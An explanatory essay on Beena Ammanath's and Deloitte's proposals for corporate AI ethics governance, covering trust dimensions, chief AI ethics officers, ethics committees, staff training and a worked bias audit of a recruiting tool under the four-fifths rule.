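# Beena Ammanath on corporate AI ethics governance and chief AI ethics officers

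## What Ammanath wants corporate AI governance to achieve

Corporate AI governance is the policies, roles and procedures through which a company decides what AI it will build or buy, what that AI may do, and who is responsible if it causes harm. Some companies put a chief AI ethics officer in charge, a senior executive who sets the company's AI ethics principles and sees that staff and processes follow them. Others rely on a committee or their lawyers. Beena Ammanath, a computer scientist who heads the Global Deloitte AI Institute, the AI research unit of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, has advised companies on these choices since at least 2021. She wants governance to make a company's AI deserve customers' and employees' trust. She also expects companies that achieve this to adopt AI faster, because their teams will know the limits on its use.

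### Career and writings

Ammanath said in *An Outlook on AI Ethics with Beena Ammanath*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, that she began as a database developer and set up the first business intelligence team at the online broker E\*TRADE. According to Protocol, a technology news site, she also held data and AI posts at Bank of America, GE and Hewlett Packard before joining Deloitte in 2019. At GE and HP she built AI products and brought them to market. Her projects have included models that predicted jet engine failures and wind turbine output, and software that tuned servers or managed documents.

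Hardly any of that work involved judging people, which explains much of her later argument. When AI ethics became a public subject, most of the discussion was about bias, which had little to do with most of what she had built. She told Protocol that she "really didn't want to" join the debate, and did so because she thought the public was hearing only one side of it. The result was *Trustworthy AI*, a book for executives that Wiley published in March 2022. In it, she gives a chapter to each of nine qualities that make AI trustworthy, then a chapter to practice, where she advises executives to work out which qualities matter in a given case and build them in through people, processes and technology.

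She has set out her views on governance in many shorter pieces too. Deloitte published *Does your company need a Chief AI Ethics Officer, an AI Ethicist*, which deals with roles, and BigDATAwire's *Looking For An AI Ethicist?* (2021) credits that piece's recommendations to her. Ammanath (2021) returned to the subject in *Harvard Business Review* with *Thinking Through the Ethics of New Tech…Before There's a Problem*. She has also written with Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies on AI ethics. Her more recent views come mostly from interviews. In Crouse's *Head of AI and Similar Leadership Roles are Here to Stay*, she discussed the chief AI officer, an executive responsible for a company's whole use of AI. In Overby's *Board AI Maturity Grows* (2025) and Prince's *The AI-Enabled Board*, she discussed what company directors should oversee.

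Ammanath probably no longer runs Deloitte's technology ethics work. What appears to be the newest version of Deloitte's profile page, *Beena Ammanath*, mentions her second book, *Zero Latency Leadership*, and lists the AI Institute, an AI Academy and an AI Incubator under her, but no ethics post. CES's speaker page, *Beena Ammanath*, apparently for the January 2026 trade show, doesn't list one either. An older version of the Deloitte page lists her as leading "Trustworthy Tech Ethics", and ZDNET's *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce* introduced her around 2024 as head of the firm's Technology Trust Ethics practice.

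Deloitte sells much of what she recommends. In *Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI*, the firm offers to set up clients' AI governance, assess their risks, test their models and prepare them for regulators. It also builds AI, and Protocol noted its $106 million contract from 2020 for the Pentagon's AI development platform. Ammanath told Protocol that she does no client work but advises the Deloitte teams that do. Still, the firm gains whenever a company concludes that its governance is inadequate, which is a reason to want outside evidence for a claim that most companies are unprepared, though not to distrust a definition of fairness.

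### The seven trust dimensions

The trust dimensions are the qualities Ammanath and Deloitte use to judge an AI system. Deloitte launched its Trustworthy AI framework in August 2020 with six dimensions, and has since separated responsibility from accountability to make seven. Ammanath describes the framework as one she released herself, while Deloitte presents it as the firm's. Her book covers the same dimensions in nine chapters because she separates transparency from explainability and safety from security.

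In plain terms, the seven are these:

- Transparency and explainability: people know when they are dealing with AI, and someone can explain how it reached its result. Ammanath's example is a telephone line on which the voice belongs to a machine; callers would want to know.
- Fairness and impartiality: the system gives people equitable access and outcomes. A mortgage model that marks applicants down for their ethnic heritage fails.
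- Robustness and reliability: the system stays accurate over time and copes with messy data. A wind turbine model should still forecast well in weather that it has rarely met.
- Respect for privacy: the company uses data only for the purpose it stated, and people can opt out. A shop that takes an address for a delivery and quietly merges it with purchased data to build a marketing profile breaks this rule.
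- Safety and security: the system does no physical, financial or emotional harm, and criminals cannot corrupt it. A bank might pay testers to attack its fraud detector before thieves do.
- Responsibility: the company asks whether it ought to release the system at all. An employer might shelve a monitoring tool that works perfectly well because of what it would do to the staff.
- Accountability: a human being answers for the system's decisions. If a model wrongly refuses a loan, a manager at the lender has to answer for it, even if a vendor built the model.

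These definitions leave the hard decisions to the company. Deloitte AI Institute's *Trustworthy AI—on a + note* (2021) concedes that fairness is "somewhat nebulous" and tells organizations to define it for each application. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment perfectly, and 80% of applicants in one group would repay but only 60% in another. If the lender approves exactly those who would repay, it judges every applicant correctly but approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To equalize the rates, it must turn away people in the first group who would repay or lend to people in the second who would default. Either policy could be called fair, so a company that has adopted fairness as a dimension still has to choose between them. It also has to choose when dimensions conflict. For example, checking a model for ethnic bias is much easier with data on ethnicity, which the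 company may have good privacy reasons not to collect.

So the framework is best read as a list of questions that someone in the company must settle. Who settles them, and with what authority, matters at least as much as the list.

### Why the use decides which dimensions matter

Ammanath's central claim is that the ethics of an AI system depend on what people use it for, so she does not ask companies to pursue all seven dimensions equally hard everywhere. Her summary of *Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a tool that detects people. One company uses it in a self-driving car to avoid pedestrians, and another uses it in a sports stadium to count visits to the concession stands. An error on the road can kill someone, while an error at the stadium only makes a sales statistic less accurate. A reliability rule based only on the software would therefore be too strict for the stadium or too lax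 for the car.

Her other pair of examples comes from hospitals. When AI diagnoses patients, she told Protocol, bias is "a terrible, terrible thing", since some groups would get worse care. When AI predicts MRI machine failures so that an engineer can make repairs beforehand, she sees little room for bias and cares about reliability. She says bias usually isn't an issue in systems that use no human data. On the Pondering AI podcast, she said a company predicting machine failures on a factory floor might leave fairness out of its AI principles, but a retailer could not.

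This is a sensible way to use limited attention. It also corrects the mistake of equating AI ethics with bias. A firm that makes this mistake could pass every fairness test and still ship an unreliable safety system. But somebody has to classify the use at the start, when the team knows least about it.

One of Ammanath's stories shows how that can go wrong. She was working with a jet engine manufacturer on a model to predict engine failures, a project that seemed to involve no human data. The team noticed that the readings also revealed how individual pilots flew, including habits that wore the engines out. The company wanted to use this in the pilots' performance evaluations. The team asked the US aviation regulator whether any guidelines applied, and there were none. It decided not to share the data on individual pilots, and the airline improved its training instead. The anecdote has no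 date or company name, but it shows how a project about reliability can raise privacy questions that nobody planned for. Ammanath therefore tells teams to keep asking, as a system spreads, whether its ethical implications have changed.

Facial recognition poses a different problem for the argument. Ammanath told Protocol that bias is intolerable when police use the technology to flag criminals. But she asked whether a biased system at traffic lights might still be worth using to find victims of human trafficking, if it did 60% better than people working alone. The question is reasonable, though the figure is hypothetical. Fairness still matters in this case. Someone might accept the unfairness in order to find more victims, but the people whom the system overlooks or misidentifies would bear the harm. A company that marks fairness "not applicable" to such a project hides a trade-off it should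 have debated.

### Why the company has to do this itself

If the risk depends on the use, whoever chooses the use carries much of the responsibility. Ammanath argues that ethics is not a problem for Big Tech alone. She distinguishes the few companies that build AI tools from the far larger number that apply them, and told Protocol that those using AI are "equally responsible". Her reason, given on Pondering AI, is that a technology company supplies a foundation for many industries and has little control over how they use it. It can add safeguards and disclose what it has tested the product for, but the customer has to notice when its own plans go beyond those tests.

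"Equally" probably overstates the buyer's share of responsibility. A retailer that buys a recruiting tool can decide whether to use it on applicants and can watch the results, but it often cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. Ammanath's argument establishes that the buyer has duties the seller cannot perform, but not that the two are equally responsible. For defects hidden inside the product, the builder seems to bear the larger share.

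Her other reasons concern the law. In the 2021 paper, Deloitte described laws and regulations as "almost always lagging what the technology can do". On Pondering AI, Ammanath compared regulating AI to setting speed limits while engineers are still developing the car and people are already driving it. She also holds that no single set of rules can fit every scenario, because uses of AI differ so much.

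The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, supports her point about delay. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models while the bill was under negotiation. The duties for many high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act gives less support to her point about unforeseeable uses. It regulates largely by use, and its high-risk list includes judging people's creditworthiness and targeting job advertisements, the two examples of AI going wrong in Deloitte's 2021 paper. No statute will name every use, but the Act names many of those most likely to hurt people, and the Commission can add to the list. Companies that deploy high-risk systems have duties alongside the developers.

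Ammanath told Pondering AI that she expected growing awareness to lead to best practices, policies and regulations, and that she welcomed all of them as guardrails. In EqualAI's podcast episode *Beena Ammanath (Deloitte)*, she urged policymakers as well as companies to build their frameworks around use cases, which is roughly what the EU did. More recently, in her interview with Prince, she advised boards to "continually update frameworks to reflect evolving regulatory and societal expectations". Self-regulation in her sense covers the years before there is a law and the uses that the law leaves out. Where a law does apply, the company is no longer alone in deciding which dimensions matter.

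### The diagnosis: responsibility scattered among busy people

According to the 2021 paper, companies don't already do this because of how they are organized. Deloitte wrote that most companies scatter responsibility for AI ethics across various roles, whose holders all have other duties that in practice come first. Programmers have to build powerful systems quickly. Businesspeople look for the value in a system and miss the harm it might do to customers or society. When a problem does surface, the company tends to treat it as a regulatory and legal matter and ask whether the system is legal. Hardly any company employs someone whose main job is to find and deal with such problems across the whole business. The people involved also tend to know technology, business and law, but few know psychology, sociology or philosophy.

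The neglect is harmful because an AI system can repeat the same unfair decision across an entire customer base before anyone checks, whereas an employee can treat only a limited number of people unfairly.

Deloitte gave no count of companies to support the word "most", and this sort of claim brings a consultancy business. But the mechanism seems plausible, and Ammanath's account of herself supports part of it. She told Protocol that she is an engineer who likes to focus on "all the cool things technology can do", and that thinking about how they might go wrong is not in her DNA. The situation may also have changed since 2021. In a later Deloitte survey that she described to ZDNET, 52% of respondents said that chief ethics officers always take part in making policies for the ethical use of AI. That is weak evidence that the problem has been solved, since executives were describing their own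 companies, and a person can help write a policy without having the time or power to enforce it.

Deloitte wants everyone involved with AI to take responsibility for its ethics and give them a higher priority in their daily work. But these are the same programmers and managers whose other duties crowd ethics out, and asking them to care more will not change what their bosses reward. The paper therefore also calls for a senior executive to lead the effort, backed by a team of specialists.

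## Choosing an ethics leader and a committee

### Why one AI ethicist is not enough

The title of Deloitte's 2021 paper asks whether a company should appoint a chief AI ethics officer, hire an ethicist, set up a council or do all three. An AI ethicist is a specialist who advises on the ethics of AI systems, usually without executive authority. Deloitte gave two reasons why hiring an ethicist would not be enough, though many companies thought it would be.

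The first reason is credibility. The job calls for knowledge of technology, regulation, business, philosophy, psychology and sociology, and almost nobody is convincing in all of them. Credibility matters because an ethicist often has to ask for things that developers and managers would not have chosen themselves. An ethicist who gets a technical detail wrong gives the engineers an excuse to ignore everything else. The second reason is that the company will keep finding new uses for AI, so even someone who could cover the whole field today would soon have too much to do.

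Deloitte compared this with the rush to hire data scientists a few years earlier. Companies wanted a mix of skills that very few people have, and many weren't sure what to do with the people they hired. Many later divided the job among specialists in preparing data, data engineering, machine learning, and testing and deploying models. Ammanath told BigDATAwire that AI ethics needs the same "combination play".

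The comparison with a data science team is a good argument for dividing up the work, but it doesn't account for managers' power. A data science team makes something its managers asked for, while an ethics team sometimes has to tell managers to delay or drop what they want. Managers can ignore a well-qualified team as easily as a poorly qualified individual.

Deloitte listed four capabilities that the ethics leader and team need between them:

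- Technical knowledge: they won't write the code, but they should understand, for instance, how a system obtains users' consent and whether anyone can inspect the model's reasoning.
- Regulatory knowledge: they should know the current law and have a view of what lawmakers are likely to do next.
- Business and industry knowledge: without it, they may write rules so burdensome that staff ignore them.
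- Communication: they have to listen, explain and persuade across departments, often without authority over the people they are persuading.

Oddly, the four capabilities don't include ethics or require knowledge of philosophy, psychology or sociology, even though Deloitte had complained that companies lack people who know these subjects. In a *Harvard Business Review* article later that year, however, Ammanath advised companies to involve anthropologists, sociologists and philosophers, and to add experts in law, education or media when a particular technology requires them.

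### What the executive is for

Deloitte suggested that a chief trust officer or a chief AI ethics officer lead the team, arguing that an ethicist lacks the authority to lead AI ethics across a company. Ethicists would work for that executive.

The executive and the team are responsible for bringing ethical, social and political considerations into the design of AI systems, advising staff on good practice, guarding against unintended harm, and making sure that someone is accountable for each of the company's AI decisions. In her article, Ammanath added that the leader needs "both the responsibility and the authority to marshal necessary resources". She pointed to hospitals as a precedent, since their ethics officers have long overseen questions in research and clinical practice.

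Ammanath's article says that most organizations would probably benefit from having one person in charge of technology ethics, and that they should "consider" a chief ethics officer. But she told BigDATAwire that much depends on an organization's context and maturity. By that test, a chief AI ethics officer is worth having at companies that build AI or are advanced in using it. A company with two purchased AI tools could give the duty to an existing executive.

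### What happened to ethics staff without authority

Some of the best evidence for putting an executive in charge comes from technology companies around 2022. Sanna Ali of Stanford University contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25 for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). Of these, 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI, and the other four gave an outside view. Their employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. Many people refused to be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

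Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, but this achieved little. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders wanted frequent launches, so a recommendation that threatened a launch date was likely to fail. One director, whose company academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms, told Ali that he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

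Performance targets made things worse. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that keeping a harmful feature would lose more money than fixing it, and he never saw any while he was there. The company reorganized so often that he had three bosses in three months, and ethics staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them each time. Another man, who had founded his employer's AI ethics work, left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection.

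Of the 25 interviewees, 24 had graduate degrees, so expertise doesn't seem to have been the main shortage. The fourth capability Deloitte recommended hiring for was persuading people without having authority over them. The people Ali interviewed were often good at this. One very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. But the results depended on whom the ethics staff happened to be dealing with. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali concluded that ethics staff need formal authority to require fixes, compulsory early reviews, and rewards for product teams that cooperate.

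The study can't show how common these problems were, because the sample was small and unhappy staff may have been more willing to talk. It also didn't compare companies with and without a chief AI ethics officer, so it supports Ammanath's account of the problem better than her proposed solution. If the chief executive overruled the ethics officer at every launch, the officer would be in much the same position as the people Ali interviewed.

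### Can one person weigh value and risk?

By 2023 Ammanath was recommending a broader role. She told Crouse that a company of any size needs a senior leader for AI, whom she called a head of AI or chief AI officer. This person looks at value and risk together, decides when and where the company should use AI, and sets the guardrails. A company new to AI should look for someone who knows AI and the company's industry, and probably has a business degree. A company built around AI would also want a deep technologist. She again warned against looking for a "unicorn" and said the leader should hire deputies to cover the gaps.

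This is compatible with the 2021 advice, since a company could have both posts. But many companies will fund only one, and neither of her hiring profiles includes a background in ethics.

There is a good case for combining the jobs. Someone who must answer for both profit and harm can settle a trade-off in one decision, and will hear about a project long before an outside reviewer does. But companies measure profit more carefully than harm. Suppose a chief AI officer has promised $10 million in savings by December from a tool that sorts customer complaints, and in November her team finds that it misjudges complaints written in poor English. If she delays the tool, everyone will see that she missed her target, but if she releases it on time, the customers who get worse service may never find out why.

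Deloitte's *The Tech C-suite Reset* (2026) reports on a survey of 662 senior technology leaders about the measures that will most define executives' success. For chief data and analytics officers, 32% chose business value from data and AI, and 31% chose trusted data governance and responsible AI, so one executive can be judged on both. For chief information officers, however, AI adoption and value came first at 46%, and responsible AI wasn't among the top three measures. These are expectations, and bonuses may depend on different measures.

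One person can probably do both jobs when the failures that hurt other people also hurt the company, such as when a machine breaks down. But when the company can profit from a system that harms outsiders, somebody else should be able to refuse it.

Deloitte UK chose the broader role for itself, making Hayley McKelvey its first chief AI officer from June 1, 2026, with a seat on its executive. She is to drive AI strategy in client services and internal operations, and to speed the firm's progress towards becoming the UK's leading "AI-enabled professional services firm". McKelvey said her priority was using AI "responsibly and strategically", but Deloitte UK's announcement puts value first and lists no specific ethics duties. Consulting Magazine's *Deloitte UK Appoints First Chief AI Officer to Spearhead Enterprise AI Strategy* (2026) did describe the post as overseeing ethical deployment. The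 appointment covers only the UK firm, which is legally separate from the rest of Deloitte, and is not evidence of Ammanath's own influence.

### Committees that advise and committees that decide

An AI ethics committee brings together people from several departments to advise or decide on AI ethics questions. Deloitte's web version of the 2021 paper mentions a council in its title but doesn't describe one. BigDATAwire reported that Deloitte recommended one or more advisory boards, external or internal. Ammanath has since proposed two other groups, one with Reid Blackman in 2022 (Blackman and Ammanath, in *Ethics and AI*) and one in her interview with Crouse.

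| Committee | Members | Task | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| External advisory board (2021) | Unspecified | Help with customers' and partners' concerns and with changing regulations | Advice |
| Internal advisory board (2021) | Unspecified | Keep the company's decision-makers informed about AI ethics work | Advice |
| Senior working group (2022, with Blackman) | Technologists, legal or compliance experts, ethicists, business leaders | Understand the company's ethical risks and drive its work on them | Comes from the members' seniority |
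| Cross-business group (2023) | Leaders of each business line and of functions such as finance, HR and marketing | Evaluate and rank proposed uses of generative AI | Sets priorities; no stated veto |

The working group is the best designed of these, because each kind of member has a separate job. Technologists say what is feasible, and lawyers check that new measures fit existing ones. Ethicists look for dangers that outdated regulations don't cover, and business leaders keep the measures affordable.

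The cross-business group will know much more about what the company wants from AI. But its members are mostly the people who want the projects. If the head of marketing and the head of HR each have a favorite project, they have a reason to approve both without much scrutiny. A company that uses this group should add at least a lawyer and an ethicist.

None of the four has a clear right to stop a project. Blackman's own writing points towards a stronger committee. His *Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee* (2022) stresses, as Deloitte does, that one faulty AI system can harm a great many people. That is a reason to review a system before release, when the company can still prevent the harm. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Ethics of Managing People's Data* recommends his article as a guide to setting up a corporate version of an institutional review board, a committee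 that reviews medical research on people before it starts and can refuse to approve it. The association suggests four to seven members, and notes that the London School of Economics uses its full board only for the most complicated projects.

An article in Fortune (2022) went further, proposing that the head of the AI committee, ideally the chief risk officer, sign off on every AI project and that the committee have a veto. The model is a commercial bank, where the people who make the loans don't have final authority over the risk.

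Giving a committee a veto has drawbacks. IndiaAI's *Ethics Committees* warns that a committee with governing power can become a barrier to adoption, and that executives may not want to join one without legal protection. An advisory committee can turn into a "talking shop", since executives remain free to do nothing.

Frank Buytendijk, a digital ethicist at the research firm Gartner, prefers advice for another reason. In Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, he said that managers who could lose control of their projects will stop bringing their dilemmas to the committee. He also said that the advisory boards he had talked to almost never had their recommendations ignored. This seems to conflict with a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. Perhaps the boards he talked to had unusually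 strong backing, or had learned to recommend only what managers would accept.

His worry about secrecy applies only if managers can choose whether to seek advice. A company could sensibly make advice optional for ordinary projects and require approval for systems that make or shape important decisions about people.

### How common the roles are

More organizations are appointing chief AI officers, but surveys differ widely on how fast the share is growing. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders and found that 76% of their organizations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. Another 2026 survey, reported in JD Supra's *The State of AI*, found that 38.5% had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1%. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of companies. Some of the increase IBM found may also come from new titles for people already doing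 the work.

Ethics posts seem much rarer. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the role of chief AI ethics officer had not become common outside large technology vendors. Companies often avoid the word "ethics" and hire for "responsible AI" or "AI governance". Some give the work to the data protection officer, who may not know what to ask about a model that an outside company trained on outside data.

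In *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, Frimpong and Botchey (2026) surveyed 351 organizations in six world regions. Many used AI without any formal governance role. Where roles existed, they often lacked authority and resources, and few were executive posts. The survey sought out organizations that visibly used AI or worked on governing it, so a random sample might well show weaker governance.

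Companies without such posts may still be working on AI governance. In a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people, 77% said their organization was doing so (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025, *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*). About half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The report found no clear best way to organize the work. Large companies can split it among several roles, while small ones look for one person who can do everything, though according to Ammanath such a person hardly exists.

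Companies seem to follow Ammanath's advice about specialists more readily than her advice about leaders. In Deloitte's *Importance of ethical AI guidelines and policies corresponds with revenue growth* (2024), 53% of executives said their organizations were hiring or planning to hire AI ethics researchers, 53% compliance specialists, and 51% technology policy analysts. Only 38% said the same of a chief ethics officer and 36% of a chief trust officer. Ammanath described this to ZDNET as a trend towards specialized roles.

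But a company needs several specialists and only one chief, and some already had the chief, so one would expect a gap. The survey also covered just 100 US executives, and even with a random sample of that size, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points. TechRepublic's *Businesses Seek to Balance AI Innovation and Ethics, According to Deloitte* covered a later Deloitte survey of 100 executives, in which only 27% had hired or planned to hire someone called an AI ethicist.

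### Does an ethics officer let everyone else off?

Buytendijk's more basic objection to the post is that appointing an AI ethics officer may lead everyone else in the company to conclude that making the right ethical decisions is that officer's job, when it ought to be part of management. The technology ethicist Cennydd Bowles similarly argued in *My take on chief ethics officers* that such an executive would be too far from the product and design teams, where most ethical decisions happen, and would become an "oracle" who passes judgment.

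Ali's interviews suggest this is a real danger. Some product teams tried to hand ethics entirely to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model.

Ammanath replies that chief ethics officers share the responsibility with the other executives, the board, specialists and ordinary employees. These officers have become a mainstay, she told ZDNET, but "it is not their responsibility alone". This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection by itself. Her case for an ethics leader began with the complaint that companies scatter responsibility among people who are busy with other things, and telling all of them that they are responsible might not change that.

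The reply works better if different people are accountable for different things. A product manager could be accountable for any harm the product does, with their pay and promotion depending on it. The ethics officer would be accountable for the standards, the quality of the advice, and stopping any release that fails to meet the standards. Then the manager couldn't pass the problem on, and the officer wouldn't have to rely on persuasion alone.

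### Two companies

A packaging manufacturer with 400 employees might buy software to predict when its machines will fail. The company doesn't build AI, and the model runs on temperature and vibration readings. By Ammanath's criteria, it doesn't need a chief AI ethics officer, but it does need a senior leader for AI. The head of operations could take this on, because a missed failure would cost the company money and endanger workers. A small group from maintenance, safety, IT and HR could meet every few months. HR should be included because the readings might later show how individual operators treat the machines, as happened with the pilots in Ammanath's jet engine story. If managers then want to use the data in performance reviews, the company should get legal and ethical advice first.

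A hypothetical company with 150 employees makes software that ranks job applicants. If its 200 customers each have 1,000 applicants a year, one flaw could affect 200,000 people. The company is smaller than the manufacturer but has a far better reason to appoint a chief AI ethics officer, because it builds AI, uses personal data and influences who gets a job. Its customers are employers, who may be happy with a ranking that treats some applicants unfairly, especially if it saves time, so the head of product shouldn't make the final decision on whether such a ranking is acceptable.

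The officer could have a small staff and hire an employment lawyer and a psychologist by the day. An external board might include people who have recently looked for work, since applicants have no other say in the company's decisions. The company needs a committee that can block releases, and a rule that only the chief executive can overrule it, and only in writing. It should also decide in advance which changes must go to the committee, such as a new model, a new country or a new type of job. Otherwise a salesperson could promise a customer a feature before anyone on the committee has heard of it.

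## Building ethics checks into AI projects

An ethics leader and a committee can deal only with the problems they hear about. Ammanath therefore wants ordinary employees to spot risks in the AI they buy, build or use, and to know where to report them. She described the procedure in a 2022 interview with Kate Kaye for Protocol.

### From principles to the project plan

Executives and directors first agree on the company's AI ethics principles. The company then teaches them to every employee, perhaps by extending the integrity training that new staff already get on their first day. All employees should then know what to ask about an AI tool, and whom to call if they don't get good answers. Finally, Ammanath wants each project team to record in its plan how the project could go wrong, whom it could leave behind and where it is vulnerable. The team would put this beside the expected return, which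 had its own column or section in every project she had worked on. She calls this the "bare minimum".

The order makes sense. If leaders haven't agreed on principles, trainers have nothing definite to teach, and an employee who raises a concern may get opposite answers from two executives.

Putting the project check next to the expected return is the cleverest part, because whoever approves the money also has to look at the possible harm. But the harm will rarely be described as precisely as the return. If one entry reads "saves $400,000 a year" and the other "may disadvantage some applicants", most managers will find it easier to act on the first. The check would influence decisions more if the team had to quantify the harm wherever it could.

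Ammanath insists on training everyone, which is more than some companies do. According to MIT Sloan, the Canadian bank Scotiabank requires data ethics education for its analytics teams, while all employees agree each year to follow a code of conduct that includes its data ethics policy. The required education covers the people who build models but could miss someone in another department who is choosing a product from a vendor's website.

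There is less evidence about whether training works. Ammanath told ZDNET that executives in Deloitte's survey ranked clear ethics guidelines as the most effective way to communicate AI ethics to staff, with workshops and training near the top. These rankings were executives' opinions, and nobody tested whether staff could recognize a risky project after training. About 45% of the organizations were training their workforce in AI, but that training may have covered little beyond how to use a chatbot. In 2023, Deloitte's technology ethics team released a foundational course that teaches employees to spot ethical risks and suggests ways anyone can address them.

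### Winning over staff, and the people who buy AI

Employees can sit through a course and ignore it. Ammanath and Reid Blackman took up this problem in a 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article. Monitaur's *Everyone in Your Organization Needs to Understand AI Ethics*, a summary of the article, lists their six ways to win support, to which the examples here are additions:

- Remove the fear of AI by teaching the basics. A nurse who thinks she needs to understand the mathematics will probably say nothing.
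- Use examples from the company's own industry. Bank staff will learn more from a loan refusal than from a self-driving car.
- Connect AI ethics to values the company already professes.
- Turn abstract policies into instructions. "Be fair" tells a recruiter much less than "compare the shortlisting rates for men and women before you sign the contract".
- Enlist people across the company whom their colleagues listen to.
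- Keep teaching, since one course won't cover next year's tools.

The instruction to make policies concrete probably matters most. Without it, the other five could produce employees who care about AI ethics but do not know how to apply it in their daily work.

Ammanath and Blackman also warned that senior leaders, technical teams and procurement officers lack the perspective to see AI's ethical risks. Procurement officers are easy to overlook because companies tend to associate AI ethics with the people who write code. But a procurement officer can bring a system into the company without any data scientist examining it. If the purchasing form covers only price, security and delivery, the vendor has no reason to bring up anything else. A company that buys most of its AI should put the ethics check on that form, where it will catch more than it would in a software team's planning documents.

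### The intern and the recruiting tool

Ammanath's example of an employee who needs this training is a marketing intern evaluating an AI recruiting tool. She did not develop the case further, so the details and figures below are invented.

Suppose the company's principles include fairness, one of the trust dimensions. The intern has taken the course and realizes that a tool that ranks people could treat some of them unfairly. She asks the vendor whether the tool favors men, and the vendor replies that the software never sees an applicant's sex. But the software could still mark people down for something that differs between the sexes, such as a career break to raise children. Unsatisfied, she calls the person named in her training, who tells the team to complete a project check before anyone signs a contract.

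One of Ammanath's questions is "Who is it going to leave behind?" The team could answer it by running the tool on last year's applications and counting who is shortlisted, instead of just discussing it and writing "older applicants, possibly." If the tool shortlisted 100 of 500 men and 60 of 500 women, the rates would be 20% and 12%, and the women's rate divided by the men's would be 0.6.

The project check catches the gap only if the company requires a trial as part of it. The training and the phone call prompted the team to look, but neither could have revealed the 12%.

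Ammanath's questions don't include a threshold for deciding whether 0.6 is too low. The best-known one in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted by four federal agencies in 1978. In the version published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination (EEOC (2024)), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. With men selected at 20%, the tool would have to select at least 16% of the women, or 80, which is 20 more than it did.

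The rule is only a rough guide, and sample size matters a great deal. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap as large as this one would occur by luck less than once in a thousand trials. If the tool had shortlisted 10 of 50 men and 6 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but luck would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The guidelines allow for this, and for the opposite case, in which the ratio is above 0.8 but there is still a real problem. If a big employer's tool shortlisted 20% of 50,000 men and 17% of 50,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, and 1,500 fewer women than men would make the list.

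A gap gives the company a reason to find out what is causing it and whether that factor predicts how well people do the job. The tool may still be fair, since the men who applied might have been better qualified on average.

### A threshold the government wants to withdraw

The federal government now rejects the approach behind the four-fifths rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII is the main federal law against job discrimination. Under disparate-impact liability, an employer can violate it through a practice that disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. The office argued that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. Its opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind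 the courts.

The guidelines were still in effect when the office wrote. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the EEOC projected in its agenda a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. The rule of thumb is therefore probably still in effect in December 2026, but not for much longer.

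Employers can still lose a lawsuit over a gap like the intern's. Ogletree Deakins explained that Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them after the guidelines are gone. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautioned that the opinion doesn't excuse employers from monitoring their selection tools.

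The opinion does affect how the company should fix the problem. Adding 20 women to the shortlist would mean selecting people because of their sex, which could itself be illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel points to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case in which New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, but it lost the case because it lacked strong evidence that such a claim would have succeeded. The company in the example would have a stronger legal position if it found that the tool was penalizing career breaks, established that breaks don't predict performance, and had the vendor remove them as a factor for that reason. It should ask an employment lawyer before making any change.

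An intern shouldn't decide whether to keep using the tool. The head of HR could, but she may be keen on the time it saves, so the ethics leader or committee should have to approve any tool that falls below the company's threshold. The company should set that threshold before the trial, because once the results are in, someone who wants the tool could argue that a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable. The company might require a review whenever the ratio is under 0.8 or the difference is too large to put down to chance.

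### What to write down, from design to retirement

The trial result is useful later only if someone keeps it. Blackman's list of *Publications* includes *Building Transparency into AI Projects*, a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article that he wrote with Ammanath. They recommended that companies be able to say why they chose an AI system, how they developed it, on what grounds they deployed it, how they monitor and update it, and when they would retire it. For the recruiting tool, the record might look like this:

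| Stage | What the company records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Why it wants AI for this task | Recruiters spend 600 hours a year on first readings |
| Design | What the system uses and what it ignores | Vendor removed career breaks after the first trial |
| Deployment | Who approved it, and on what evidence | Committee approved it after a second trial, ratio 0.86 |
| Monitoring | What staff measure, and how often | HR compares shortlisting rates every quarter |
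| Retirement | What would make the company stop | Two quarters in a row below 0.8 |

Ammanath and Blackman argued that this kind of openness reduces errors and misuse, spreads responsibility, makes oversight possible and shows respect for the people affected. They thought how much a company discloses should depend on the audience. Applicants should know that software is ranking them and roughly what it looks at, while an auditor needs the trial data.

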